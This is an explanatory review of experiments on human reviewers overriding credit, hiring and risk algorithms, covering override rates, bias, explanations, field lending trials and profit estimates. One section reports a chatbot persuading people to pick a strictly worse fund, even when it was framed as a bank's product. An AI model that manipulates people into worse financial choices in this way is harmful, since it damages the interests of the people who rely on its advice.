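To give advice the right weight, people also need some idea of how good it is. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested this with paid workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk, who made predictions about criminal defendants awaiting trial or about loan applicants. The workers had help from a risk assessment, which Green and Chen presented in several ways. Almost every version made the workers more accurate than they were unaided. But under every version, they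 were poor judges of both their own accuracy and the assessment's, and they didn't adjust their reliance to how well it performed. They also showed racial bias in how they responded to it.

People aided by an algorithm are commonly more accurate than unaided people but less accurate than the algorithm alone. The MIT study reported by Neuroscience News was a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to outperform people alone when they were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of the experiments predate the widespread use of language models, but this last finding fits the theory that a reviewer's overrides do more harm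 as the algorithm's errors become rarer.

### Professionals with a discriminatory model

Besides improving accuracy, human review is also meant to stop algorithms from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether it does in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

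They first recruited 528 members of the public to play applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes. They also received a loan in experimental money, which tripled in value, and chose how much to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more when the applicants they chose had solved more sums or repaid more.

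Gaudeul and colleagues compared three groups of professionals. One group of 460 decided without advice. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

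The professionals followed the two models equally often, but not very often. Even when the model's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Most would have earned more by following every recommendation, and the groups with a model earned no more than the group without one.

Low reliance didn't protect against a biased model here. Without advice, the professionals somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic model also made them less likely to choose Italians. They gave its grades little weight, but they didn't discount the part based on gender and nationality more than the rest, even though the screen showed the grade for each characteristic separately.

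Professionals who said they favoured a type of applicant also chose that type more often, and this tendency was equally strong in all three groups. So neither model strengthened or weakened people's existing biases. The models influenced choices in addition to those biases, and both influences remained even though the professionals had full authority to override the recommendations.

Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 participants and held workshops. Participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out. In the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), Commission staff conclude that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination, and recommend guidelines,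 training and continuous monitoring of outcomes.

The interviewees also believed they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular circumstances and soft qualities. The experiment couldn't test this, because they never met an applicant and the "interview score" on the screen came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. Repaying money in a game is also a poor proxy for repaying a bank, since the applicants had no contract and no credit record to protect. And the models may have been less accurate than they appeared, because Gaudeul and colleagues had no separate set of applicants to test them on. The experiment is good evidence that a professional who knows a model may discriminate won't necessarily correct for it, but much weaker evidence of how well an experienced credit officer could judge a real file.

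### Explanations, bonuses and real loans

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) used real loans of $10,000 from a private American lender. Members of the public acted as loan officers, and *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that there were 2,512 of them. Each saw pairs of unemployed borrowers. An AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both. According to the study plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), participants knew that their answers would decide what happened to actual loans if the researcher randomly selected their response.

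Some participants saw an explanation of the AI's prediction. They were more likely to override the recommendation when the explanation showed that the AI had penalised a borrower for being non-white or female.

These overrides are hard to classify as either corrected errors or spoiled recommendations. If the AI's forecast was right, funding the riskier borrower would probably lose the lender money, and the lender would count the override as a mistake. But the participants objected to how the AI had arrived at its forecast, and were presumably not disputing the forecast itself. Whether their overrides were good depends on whether repayment is the only thing that matters, which repayment data can't settle.

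Chan also varied how participants earned their bonus. For half of them, it depended on whether the loans were repaid, which gave them the same financial interest as the lender. *Explanations on Mute*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute summary of an earlier draft, gives the main figures. About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Those with a repayment bonus were more likely to look at the scores and less likely to look at the explanations. In a condition that drew attention to fairness audits, they were about 10 percentage points more likely than other participants to skip the explanation.

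That gap almost vanished when Chan replaced race and gender with arbitrary details. So people with a repayment bonus avoided explanations that could have made it uncomfortable to follow a profitable recommendation, and don't seem to have found explanations boring or useless in general. The bonus aligned their interests with the lender's, but it also made them less willing to learn something that might have led them to override the recommendation.

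A second experiment is closer to the case of the man with the hospital letter. Participants assessed a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

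This should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the high-risk label, participants now knew that the label was misleading. If something else had caused it, the certificate didn't help much. Participants needed the explanation to tell which was the case. But they offered 25.6% less for the explanation than before, as if knowing about the certificate made it unnecessary. Their offers went up, by 23.7%, only when Chan walked them through the reasoning.

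An officer with the hospital letter is in the same position. The letter justifies an override only if the missed payments caused the rejection, and she may not think to ask whether they did. Her private information and full authority don't help if she can't connect what she knows to the reasons for the score.

### Advice from language models

A credit model usually gives a score and perhaps a list of factors, but a language model can write a fluent argument for its recommendation. Recent experiments suggest that people find such arguments hard to resist.

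Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A careful participant could work out which was better without special knowledge. The share of people choosing the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. The chatbot was just as persuasive when Greubel and colleagues presented it as a bank's product and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund also influenced people, but significantly less.

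These participants had full authority and everything they needed to spot the bad advice. In the Commission's experiment, by contrast, the professionals hardly followed a grid of plus and minus signs. The people and tasks were too different to attribute the difference to the chatbot alone, but a lender shouldn't assume that officers who readily override a numerical score would be equally ready to override a written argument.

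Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied people who had private information that the AI couldn't take into account. In a pre-registered experiment with 752 participants, they varied whether people saw the AI's reasoning along with its recommendation. Seeing either brief or extensive reasoning made participants trust the AI more and agree with it more. It also made them use less of their own knowledge.

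One possible reason is that an explanation covers only the information the AI has, but reads as though it covers everything that matters. A well-written case for rejecting the man with the hospital letter would discuss his missed payments in detail and leave out the hospital. An officer who finds the argument convincing has no obvious reason to look for what it omits.

Experience may do little to prevent AI explanations from worsening reviewers' decisions. In the trade press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports on an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. Evaluators made worse decisions with AI systems that explained their reasoning than with systems that gave only a recommendation.

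Chan's participants overrode recommendations more often when they saw an explanation, whereas Chen and colleagues' participants agreed with them more often. These results are compatible because Chan's explanations revealed a reason that many people consider illegitimate, such as a penalty for being female, while the reasoning in Chen and colleagues' experiment mainly made the recommendation more persuasive. Although an explanation can help a reviewer notice a bad reason, it does not help her when the reason is good but incomplete, which is when her private information is most useful.

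### From an hour's task to a working year

Experimenters can choose cases where they know the right answer, which avoids the selective labels problem. Random assignment also lets them attribute a change in decisions to latitude or a better AI. Short tasks are therefore well suited to studying how people respond to a recommendation when everything else stays the same.

Controlled experiments are a poor guide to how often professionals will override recommendations. Sele and Chugunova's participants changed 63% of recommendations. In Catalonia, people who use RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prison inmates will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants in an experiment may feel that they are there to make changes, while an employee with a full caseload has good reason not to make them.

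Unlike employees, participants in these experiments had no supervisor and did not have to defend failed overrides at an audit. If McLaughlin and Spiess are right about fear of blame, reviewers at work will make fewer overrides than laboratory participants and will miss some good ones.

Effort may also change over time. In the first half of Dell'Acqua's main task, recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 12 seconds longer per application than those with no AI. In the second half, they spent about 8 seconds longer. Their accuracy held up, so they may have become more efficient. But the extra time shrank by a third over 32 applications, so an employer can't count on it lasting for a year.

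Reviewers probably also learn differently at work than in experiments. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment found out immediately whether each of their 12 practice decisions was right. A loan officer has many more cases to learn from than a recruiter in a one-hour task, but she may wait months to see a default and doesn't find out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

The largest gap is that most of these tasks gave people the same facts as the algorithm or fewer, which removes the main reason for letting them override it. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that results could depend on the reviewer's information and expertise. A loan officer who has spoken to the applicant might catch errors that no participant in their experiment could have seen, although the radiologists had useful information of their own and still combined it badly with the AI's predictions. Expertise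 is easier to include in an experiment than a relationship with a borrower. Hoong, for example, tested simplified AI risk signals on loan specialists.

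## Field experiments in lending

Companies that sell to other businesses often deliver goods weeks before collecting payment, which makes them lenders. They may know things about a customer that no credit model does, because their staff take its orders, visit its premises and hear from it when money is short. Unlike the members of the public in Chan's loan experiment, their staff also make lending decisions every day as part of their job. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when such suppliers get more freedom to depart from a model's recommendation.

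### A slider for suppliers

The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service that collects monthly records of what each supplier's customers owe and how late their payments are. Credit2B combines these records with credit bureau data, financial statements and other sources. Its neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time, and this prediction is used to produce a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line. The loans have no interest or covenants, so the supplier's main decision is how much to lend.

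Suppliers who answered a survey in August 2018 rated the scores 7.2 out of 10 on average. One praised the scores for well-established companies but trusted certain other clients it had got to know more than their scores suggested. On 30 November, Credit2B added a slider to the accounts of a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers, which had nearly 500,000 customers between them. The slider started at the model's credit line, and suppliers could move it towards "conservative" or "aggressive" if they had private information about the customer. The other half still saw a single fixed number. Neither group knew about the experiment.

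Suppliers without the slider still had some latitude. Most suppliers used the Credit2B report to document each loan approval. Some employers allowed no departure from the report, some allowed small ones, and some wanted a senior manager to agree. Moving the slider changed the credit line on the report, so a departure from the model no longer conflicted with the paperwork. McLaughlin and Spiess's theory predicts that removing such a burden will increase overrides even if nobody's opinion of the customers has changed.

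The experiment compares more latitude with less. It has no group in which every recommended credit line took effect unchanged, and Costello and colleagues say they weren't trying to find out whether people or machines perform better.

Credit2B didn't save the slider's movements, so the researchers compared the amount each customer owed with the model's credit line. Before the experiment, the gap averaged about 51% of the line in both groups. It then grew by 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider. For a recommended line of $10,000, that would take the average gap from about $5,100 to $6,900. Costello and colleagues call this an 18% larger increase, but they measure the gap as a share of the line. When they compared different suppliers' loans to the same customer in the same month, the extra growth was 13 points.

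Loans above the recommended line moved much further from it than loans below it, while total lending didn't detectably change. Costello and colleagues infer that suppliers made a few large increases and balanced them with many small cuts. But the estimate for total lending is too imprecise to rule out a rise or fall of around 30%.

Some of these departures probably drew on soft information. Suppliers had recorded a comment about the customer in the past year for 18% of loans with large departures from the model, compared with 6% of loans with small ones. One comment in the Credit2B files mentioned a rumour that a customer had lost its largest client. Another was an email from a man whose company was so short of cash that it often asked him to wait a week before cashing his pay cheque. He promised that the supplier would eventually be paid, because it had offered the company 45 days to pay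 from the start.

### What happened to payments and credit scores

Costello and colleagues followed the customers through January and February 2019, weighting each by how much the supplier had lent it in December. A supplier's results improved if the customers it had lent more to in December later paid better or earned higher scores. The table gives the change for suppliers with the slider minus the change for suppliers without it. A dagger marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

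| Outcome | All customers | Public companies | Private, on social media | Private, not on social media | Customers with many suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly overdue (percentage points) | −13 | −1† | −5† | −18 | +25† |
| Sent to collection (percentage points) | −0.6 | +0.6† | −0.2† | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Experian credit score (points) | +2.8 | +0.4† | +1.0† | +3.9 | −0.8† |
| Credit2B score (points) | +2.5 | +0.7† | +0.8† | +1.7 | −1.2 |

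On average, more latitude led to better results. The scores run from 0 to 100, so a gain of two or three points is modest. The fall in overdue payments looks much larger, but "newly overdue" covers money that was on schedule one month and up to 30 days late the next. Costello and colleagues call this default, although the supplier may still be paid in full.

The collection figure is hard to take literally. Before the experiment, the average collection rate was about 0.4% in one group and 0.6% in the other, so a fall of 0.6 points relative to the control group is as large as the rate was to begin with. Weighting by loan size could partly explain the discrepancy, as could a rise in the control group's rate.

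It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from better predictions. A supplier may raise a customer's credit line because it correctly expects the customer to pay, but generous terms can also make a customer more willing to pay. The man with the late pay cheque gave the 45 days as his reason for promising that the supplier would be paid. If a larger credit line earns the same goodwill, the extra lending may have caused the good payment record. The extra lending could also have raised Credit2B's own score, which may use lending patterns as an input. Experian's score doesn't use Credit2B's lending data, so its rise is better evidence that suppliers had noticed something about their customers' finances.

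### Only some opaque customers

In this experiment, suppliers with the slider did better than suppliers without it only for private companies that had neither public financial accounts nor a presence on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. They did no better for public companies or for private companies that used any of those sites. The companies where they did better were a small part of the private companies, about one in nine of the loan records that Costello and colleagues used to compare how far suppliers departed from the model. These gains were narrower than economists often expect. Economists often treat all private companies as opaque because they don't have to publish accounts, and expect a lender who knows the owner to have an advantage with any of them.

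Costello and colleagues conclude that credit models have learned to use alternative sources of information about private companies, leaving less for people to add. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. A social media account could also indicate something else, such as a larger business or better records.

For private companies on social media, the slider increased suppliers' departures from the model by only 7 percentage points, which could be chance, compared with 19 points for those without social media. Outcomes for the companies on social media may have stayed the same because suppliers hardly changed their lending to them. This small change suggests that suppliers had little to add about these companies, or believed so, but the experiment doesn't show how larger departures would have affected outcomes.

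Costello and colleagues didn't register their subgroups in advance, which raises the risk of finding a pattern by chance. They took the subgroups from earlier theories of lending and also ran a machine-learning search for the customers with the largest change in departures. The search identified private companies with at most one social media account and at least four suppliers. This supports the pattern in how suppliers used their latitude, but not the pattern in later payments, which the search didn't cover.

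### Lending more to win a sale

The slider had a different effect where suppliers competed for a customer. For customers with an above-median number of suppliers, the treated group's collections rose and Credit2B scores fell relative to the control group. Late payments also appeared to rise by 25 percentage points, but the margin of error was wide. The fall in Experian's score was too small to distinguish from chance. Credit risk therefore probably worsened, though the evidence is less consistent than for the companies without social media.

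Over the same two months, suppliers with the slider had a 68% larger increase in sales orders. This estimate is very uncertain, and the true effect could be close to zero or well over 100%. The order data are totals for each supplier, so they can't show whether the extra orders came from the contested customers. Costello and colleagues suggest that suppliers accepted more risk in exchange for sales, whereas the model was trained only to predict late payment.

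This could be sensible. Suppose a supplier spends $6,000 making goods that it sells on credit for $10,000. It gains $4,000 if the customer pays and loses $6,000 if the customer doesn't, so the sale is worthwhile whenever the chance of payment is above 60%, compared with 80% for the lender in the earlier examples. If the supplier overrides a cautious model to sell to a customer with a 70% chance of paying, it lowers the quality of its loans but raises its expected profit by $1,000.

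The result could also reflect an agency problem, with staff pursuing sales at the company's expense. The researchers couldn't observe how suppliers paid the people who moved the slider, and they didn't measure profit. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board, as the paper discloses.

### Sutherland's objection

Suppliers' departures from the model grew by 23 percentage points more for newer customers and 9 points more for older ones. If suppliers had used the slider to act on soft information, they should have departed furthest from the model for customers they had known for a long time. In a published discussion, *Technology is changing lending*, Sutherland (2020) points to this result as a problem for the private-information explanation. He adds that departures appeared larger for public than for private borrowers, although suppliers should have less to find out about public companies.

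The estimate is 21 points for public companies and 13 for private ones, but the public-company estimate comes from only 1,661 loan records and could be due to chance. The result for newer customers is firmer. Costello and colleagues attribute it to suppliers investigating customers thoroughly at the start, when the model has seen few of their transactions. If so, a supplier's advantage over the model would be largest early in the relationship and shrink as the model gets more data.

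Sutherland considers two other kinds of explanation. One is salience, or how much something stands out. Suppliers in the treatment group received an email, a webinar invitation, a homepage banner and a new control on each customer's page, all of which could have made them think harder about credit lines, whether or not they had private information. If so, a reminder to review each customer might have produced some of the same benefit without any new latitude. Researchers could test this by giving the control group the same publicity and a page where they could reconsider each credit line but not change it.

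The other explanation is specific to trade credit. A supplier might raise a credit line because the customer wants to buy more, which isn't a judgment about credit risk. Costello and colleagues tested this by comparing customers whose purchases had varied a lot over the past year with those whose purchases had been steady. Suppliers departed from the model to a similar extent for both, so unexpected demand is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cash lenders, whose borrowers don't buy from them, may still benefit less from latitude than these suppliers did.

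### Disagreeing with the algorithm at the right time

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) compared people working with an algorithm against both people alone and the algorithm alone, a benchmark the slider experiment lacks. In their field experiment, evaluators reviewed loan applications under four conditions, with either limited or rich information and with or without the algorithm's rationale.

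Evaluators using the algorithm made better decisions than either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. This result, called complementarity, was uncommon in laboratory experiments. The size of the gain varied across the four conditions.

In the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains how evaluators improved on the algorithm. It was already highly accurate, so following it was usually right, but evaluators corrected its mistakes in a relatively small set of cases. Most of the benefit came from rejecting fewer applicants who would have repaid, without a significant increase in loans that went bad.

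Wang and colleagues found that disagreement with the algorithm had a nonlinear effect, and Lu says that excessive disagreement made decisions worse. Suppose an algorithm gets 90 of 100 applications right, and a reviewer starts with the recommendations that look most doubtful. If four of her first five overrides are right, she adds three correct decisions. If three of the next five are right, her total gain is four. If she then overrides ten more and only two are right, she ends up with two fewer correct decisions than the algorithm, even though each override may seem reasonable to her.

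Differences between how the evaluators and the algorithm judged applicants led to more disagreement but didn't improve the combined decisions. For example, an evaluator who gave income more weight than the algorithm did would override some of its recommendations, but those overrides would help only if income deserved more weight in those cases.

Evaluators did benefit from what Wang and colleagues call algorithm self-contradiction. According to Lu, this happens when the factors that the algorithm highlights seem inconsistent with one another or with the case. For example, an algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant while its rationale consists mostly of a steady job, low debts and a long record of repayment. An evaluator who notices the mismatch has a reason to doubt this particular recommendation, whatever she thinks of the algorithm in general. Evaluators were more likely to disagree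 with the algorithm in such cases, and they were more often right when they did.

Showing the rationale made overrides more selective without substantially increasing disagreement, according to ASU News. Evaluators seem to have overturned more wrong recommendations ($h$ in the earlier formula) and fewer right ones ($f$), so the benefit wouldn't have shown up in their override rate.

This result contrasts with the experiments by Chen and colleagues and the one Wright reported, in which explanations led people to neglect their own knowledge or make worse decisions. The kind of explanation may account for the difference, since a list of factors can expose a contradiction that a well-written argument would hide. Unlike the participants in those experiments, the loan evaluators were also doing familiar work with cases they could compare.

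### More information, with an explanation

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a closely related experiment with a large Asian microloan company. The experiment had two stages and varied how much information evaluators had, whether they worked with the machine, and whether they saw its explanations.

Evaluators who had either a large amount of information or explanations, but not both, did not improve on the machine's decisions. When they had both, significantly fewer loans defaulted than when the machine decided alone. Prediction accuracy also rose, so the drop in defaults can't be explained only by evaluators refusing more applicants. Gaps between the treatment of men and women shrank as well.

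Lu and Zhang attribute the result to "active rethinking". An explanation draws the evaluator's attention to certain features of an application. If she also has a detailed file, she can connect those features to others she had overlooked that suggest the machine is wrong. She has little to check the explanation against without the file, and may not know where to look if the file is all she has.

An officer reviewing the case of the man with the hospital letter would need both the file, to find the letter, and the explanation, to see that the letter is relevant to the reason for the rejection.

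Surprisingly, Lu and Zhang also report that the machine could manage borderline cases, while people contributed by correcting errors in cases without a clear pattern of features. Many lenders would do the reverse and send people the applications closest to the cut-off. Overriding the machine on those applications takes less evidence, but a reviewer working from the same facts may decide them no better than the machine does. She has more scope to improve on the machine's decision in an unusual case, because a machine trained on typical applicants may assess the combination of facts wrongly.

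The two experiments share two authors and vary similar factors, so they aren't fully independent confirmation. They also differ on how often complementarity occurs. Wang and colleagues report an advantage for combined decisions that varied in size across conditions, whereas Lu and Zhang found an advantage over the machine only when evaluators had both extensive information and explanations. The safer reading is that the file and the rationale each help a reviewer more when the reviewer has both.

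### A machine instead of an underwriter

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found in *Rise of the Machines* that car loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than those underwritten by people.

The lender buys loans from car dealers across the United States. When a customer needs credit, the dealer sends the application to several lenders, which bid for the loan by offering an interest rate and a price. From 2013, this lender randomly assigned each application either to a human underwriter or to a machine that did all the underwriting. About two million applications led to 140,000 loans. The loans were risky, and nearly a quarter defaulted.

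The percentages are relative, so they look larger than the underlying differences. Jansen and colleagues put average profit at 26.4% of the amount invested in a loan for human underwriters and 2.7 percentage points higher for the machine. The machine's default rate was 1.6 points lower, even though its interest rates were 0.44 points higher on average. The researchers had to estimate future profit for the many loans still being repaid when the data ended, but the machine's advantage was similar, at 2.5 points, among the roughly 19,000 loans that didn't need an estimate.

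*Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft, notes that the data don't include rejected applications. The human and machine groups ended up with similar numbers of loans, so the machine group's higher margin is unlikely to have come from winning far fewer auctions. But Indarte (2021) pointed out in a discussion of the paper that without the rejected applications, outsiders can't fully check that the lender's random assignment worked.

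Jansen and colleagues compared human underwriters working alone with the algorithm working alone, so their experiment doesn't measure decision latitude. The underwriters had guidelines for weighing risk factors but didn't receive the machine's recommendation, so they had nothing to override, and no one reviewed the machine's decisions. The experiment doesn't show whether underwriters who saw the machine's bid would have done better or worse than the machine.

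To find out, the lender would need a third group of applications, for which underwriters could change the machine's bid. It could then add a fourth group with a limit on the size of the change. Indarte also asked how much managerial override would be desirable, which the lender can't determine from the two existing groups.

The experiment reveals weaknesses that underwriters would probably bring to their overrides, including the effect of their pay. Indarte reports that they received an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. Suppose a bid has a 20% chance of winning and would earn the lender $3,000. A slightly lower interest rate raises the chance to 21% but cuts the profit to $2,800. The underwriter's expected commission rises from $8.20 to $8.61, while the lender's expected profit falls from $600 to $588. If her quarterly pay doesn't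 make up the difference, she'll choose the lower rate.

A rule about loan size made the conflict easier to see. When a high-risk borrower wanted a loan worth more than 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate. Human underwriters approved a cluster of loans at or just under that limit, where they could still bid competitively. Those loans complied with the rule but defeated its purpose, because they went to riskier borrowers at lower interest rates. Jansen and colleagues found that within three years, the machine's loans just below the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans there, and the machine's profit advantage was 7.5 points instead of the usual 2.7.

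The human underwriters' other weakness was in judging complex loans. *Rise of the Machines* found that they performed about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and harder to predict, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the machine's stayed fairly stable. The machine's profit advantage was 4.2 points for borrowers with both a low credit score and high debts relative to their income, compared with 1.8 points for everyone else.

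Jansen and colleagues attribute this partly to people's limited ability to process many variables at once. Indarte suggested another possible explanation, that complex loans are easier to manipulate. An underwriter who wants to win the auction can more easily justify a generous bid when the file contains a confusing mix of good and bad signs. She proposed checking whether complex loans clustered more below the 125% limit. If they did, the results for complex loans would be further evidence of an agency problem rather than limited ability.

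### Why people helped in some experiments and not in another

The experiments seem to disagree about whether people improve lending decisions, but they gave people different jobs and compared them with different alternatives.

| Experiment | What people did | Comparison | Result for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Adjusted a model's credit line | Less latitude over the same model | Better on average, probably worse for contested customers |
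| Wang and colleagues | Decided with an algorithm's recommendation | People alone and algorithm alone | Better than both |
| Lu and Zhang | Decided with a machine's help | Machine alone | Fewer defaults, but only with extensive information and explanations |
| Jansen and colleagues | Decided without a recommendation | Machine alone | Lower profit and more defaults |

All four results could hold at the same lender. Its underwriters might do worse than the machine on their own but still catch some of its errors if they saw its recommendation and the reasons for it. The machine would weigh the many variables, a task at which the car-loan underwriters did worse, and the underwriters would look for its errors.

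Suppliers did best with the customers who were hardest to assess, while car underwriters did worst with theirs, probably because the loans were difficult in different ways. A private company with no accounts and no social media is hard to assess because the model has few facts about it, and a supplier who talks to the owner can add some. A car buyer with a past bankruptcy, a low income and heavy debts is hard to assess even though most of the facts are in the file. More latitude helps reviewers when facts are missing, but it doesn't make them better at combining the facts they have.

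The car underwriters did have some soft information, since dealers sometimes told them things that helped a borrower get credit, as Jansen and colleagues describe in the early draft. But dealers want to sell cars, so they have an incentive to pass on good news and withhold bad news. A supplier also hears from customers who want credit, but it can see their orders and hear rumours from others in the trade. Information that comes only from someone who benefits from an approval should carry less weight, even when the model doesn't have it.

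Suppliers and car underwriters both offered easier terms when they had rivals for the same borrower. This cost the car lender money, since its underwriters' loans were less profitable. It may have been worthwhile for the suppliers, who also earn a margin on the goods they sell, but the evidence on orders is too weak to settle this. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* reports a consistent pattern in loan records from a small-business lender, where officers added more to profit when they collected more soft information and less when they had agency problems.

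## Loan records from lenders that combine officers and algorithms

A lender in Zhejiang, China, has tried loan officers alone, then AI alone, then officers deciding on AI recommendations. Xia Chen, Qiang Cheng, Guanqun Dou and Shuai Shao study the third arrangement in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, using loans from 2024.

The company lends to small-business owners, who typically need several hundred thousand yuan. Officers assessed applications from 2016 to 2020, and AI then made every decision until mid-2023. The lender went back to human judgment because regulators had capped interest rates. It could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the losses the AI predicted, and the AI rejected so many applicants that the business struggled to grow. The lender hired new officers partly to approve more loans.

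A customer officer, whose job is to bring in applications, first helps the applicant apply. The AI then uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or rejection. It also suggests a credit line, an interest rate and a loan term, even when it recommends rejection. A loan officer talks to the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes, and has full authority over the decision and the terms.

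Officers used that authority heavily. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of the 18,490 approved loans in the study, though the sample leaves out everyone the officers refused, so this isn't an override rate. On average, officers granted a credit line of about 162,000 yuan at 14.5% interest for 25 months, while the AI had recommended 127,000 yuan at 18.2% for 17 months. A quarter of borrowers got a line at least five times as large as the AI had suggested.

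### Estimating profit under the AI's terms

The lender made every loan on the officer's terms, so nobody knows what it would have earned on the AI's terms. The researchers estimate those earnings from how each borrower actually behaved.

In their worked example, the AI recommended a line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer granted 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 and repaid it within the year. After discounting the payments at the rate banks charge one another, the lender earned 5,933 yuan. Since the AI's line was half as large, the researchers assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid it on the same dates, but at the AI's interest rate. This gives a profit of 3,491 yuan. They then divide the difference by the amount the borrower actually drew:

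$$\frac{5{,}933-3{,}491}{100{,}000}\approx 2.4\%$$

The officer's contribution is positive here only because she lent more. The AI's terms earned more per yuan lent, 7.0% compared with her 5.9%, and its credit line would have covered everything the borrower drew. If he had borrowed 100,000 yuan either way, the AI's terms would have earned about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's contribution would have been −1.0%. The researchers think people usually borrow more when their limit is higher, so they use fixed borrowing only as a check on their results. In their example, though, whether the officer helped or did harm depends on whether the borrower would have borrowed less under the AI's lower limit.

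The benchmark is even stranger for the 61% of loans that the AI recommended rejecting. The method assumes that the lender lent these borrowers the amount the AI suggested, although a lender that followed the AI would have lent them nothing.

### Why the average changed sign

The December 2025 draft of *The Value of Man in AI + Man* put the officers' average contribution at about −0.5% of the amount borrowed, but the April 2026 draft reported a positive average. The reported share of loans with a positive contribution also rose, and the table uses the later figure, from the paper's May 2026 slides.

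| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit on officers' terms | 13,153 yuan | 13,153 yuan |
| Average profit on AI's terms | 13,377 yuan | 12,109 yuan |
| Officers' mean contribution | −0.50% | +0.21% |
| Officers' median contribution | 0.02% | 0.18% |
| Loans with a positive contribution | 52% | 57% |

The loans and the officers' profits are the same in both drafts. The important change is to the interest rate used to calculate the AI's hypothetical profit on loans it had rejected. In December, the researchers used the rate the AI had suggested for each of these borrowers, but in April they used the lender's average rate on loans approved the previous month, which was nearly three percentage points lower for these loans.

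One reason for the change appeared in the December draft, which questioned whether borrowers would accept the AI's high rates and included the average rate as an alternative. The researchers also argue that if the lender had rejected these applicants, it would have lent the money to others at the average rate. But then those other borrowers' repayments should count too. The April method instead combines the average borrower's interest rate with the rejected borrower's repayments, and the lender could not have made a loan with that combination.

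Even the more favourable average is tiny compared with the variation between loans, which has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The December draft attributed its negative average to a few very bad results. Even after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values, contributions ranged from −27% to +11%.

### Equal default risk and missing refusals

The researchers also assume that a borrower is equally likely to default under both sets of terms. In a conference discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Miao Liu of Boston College called this the most troubling assumption, because a larger or longer loan may itself cause a default.

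Suppose the AI recommends lending 100,000 yuan, but the officer lends 200,000. The borrower can't keep up with the payments, and the lender loses 40% of the money, or 80,000 yuan. The borrower would have kept up with the smaller loan, and the lender would have earned 7,000 yuan, so the officer's decision cost the lender 87,000. Because the method applies the same 40% loss to the smaller loan, it calculates the cost of the officer's decision as only 40,000.

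Liu points out that an officer's discretion does the most damage in these cases. He adds that if default risk doesn't depend on the terms, the lender learns nothing more about that risk from the AI's recommended terms, which is an odd assumption about a system built to assess it.

The researchers repeated their tests on the 15,513 loans that did not default (no payment was ten or more days late) and found broadly similar results. Equal risk is more plausible for these borrowers, but the check leaves out the other 16% of loans, which include the cases that worried Liu. He suggested instead predicting late payment under the AI's amount, rate and term, or dropping the AI benchmark from some tests and studying actual late payments.

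Liu's other main objection is that the study covers only approved loans, so it omits cases where officers overrode the algorithm to refuse one. This selective labels problem probably makes soft information look more useful than it is. An officer who hears something encouraging approves the loan and records what they heard, but one who hears something worrying may refuse, and the case drops out of the sample. Liu asked how many AI-approved applications officers refused. He would have little concern if the share were under 5%, but would want stronger caveats at 20% or 30%.

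### When officers added to profit

The study is more informative about when officers do better or worse than about whether they help on average. The researchers controlled for the officer, so the estimates below don't simply reflect differences between officers. Each estimate is how much an officer's contribution differs when the condition applies, as a percentage of the amount borrowed.

| Condition (April 2026 draft) | Difference |
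|---|---|
| Officer's comment is among the longest quarter | +0.37 |
| Comment mentions business prospects | +0.22 |
| Comment mentions family support | +0.46 |
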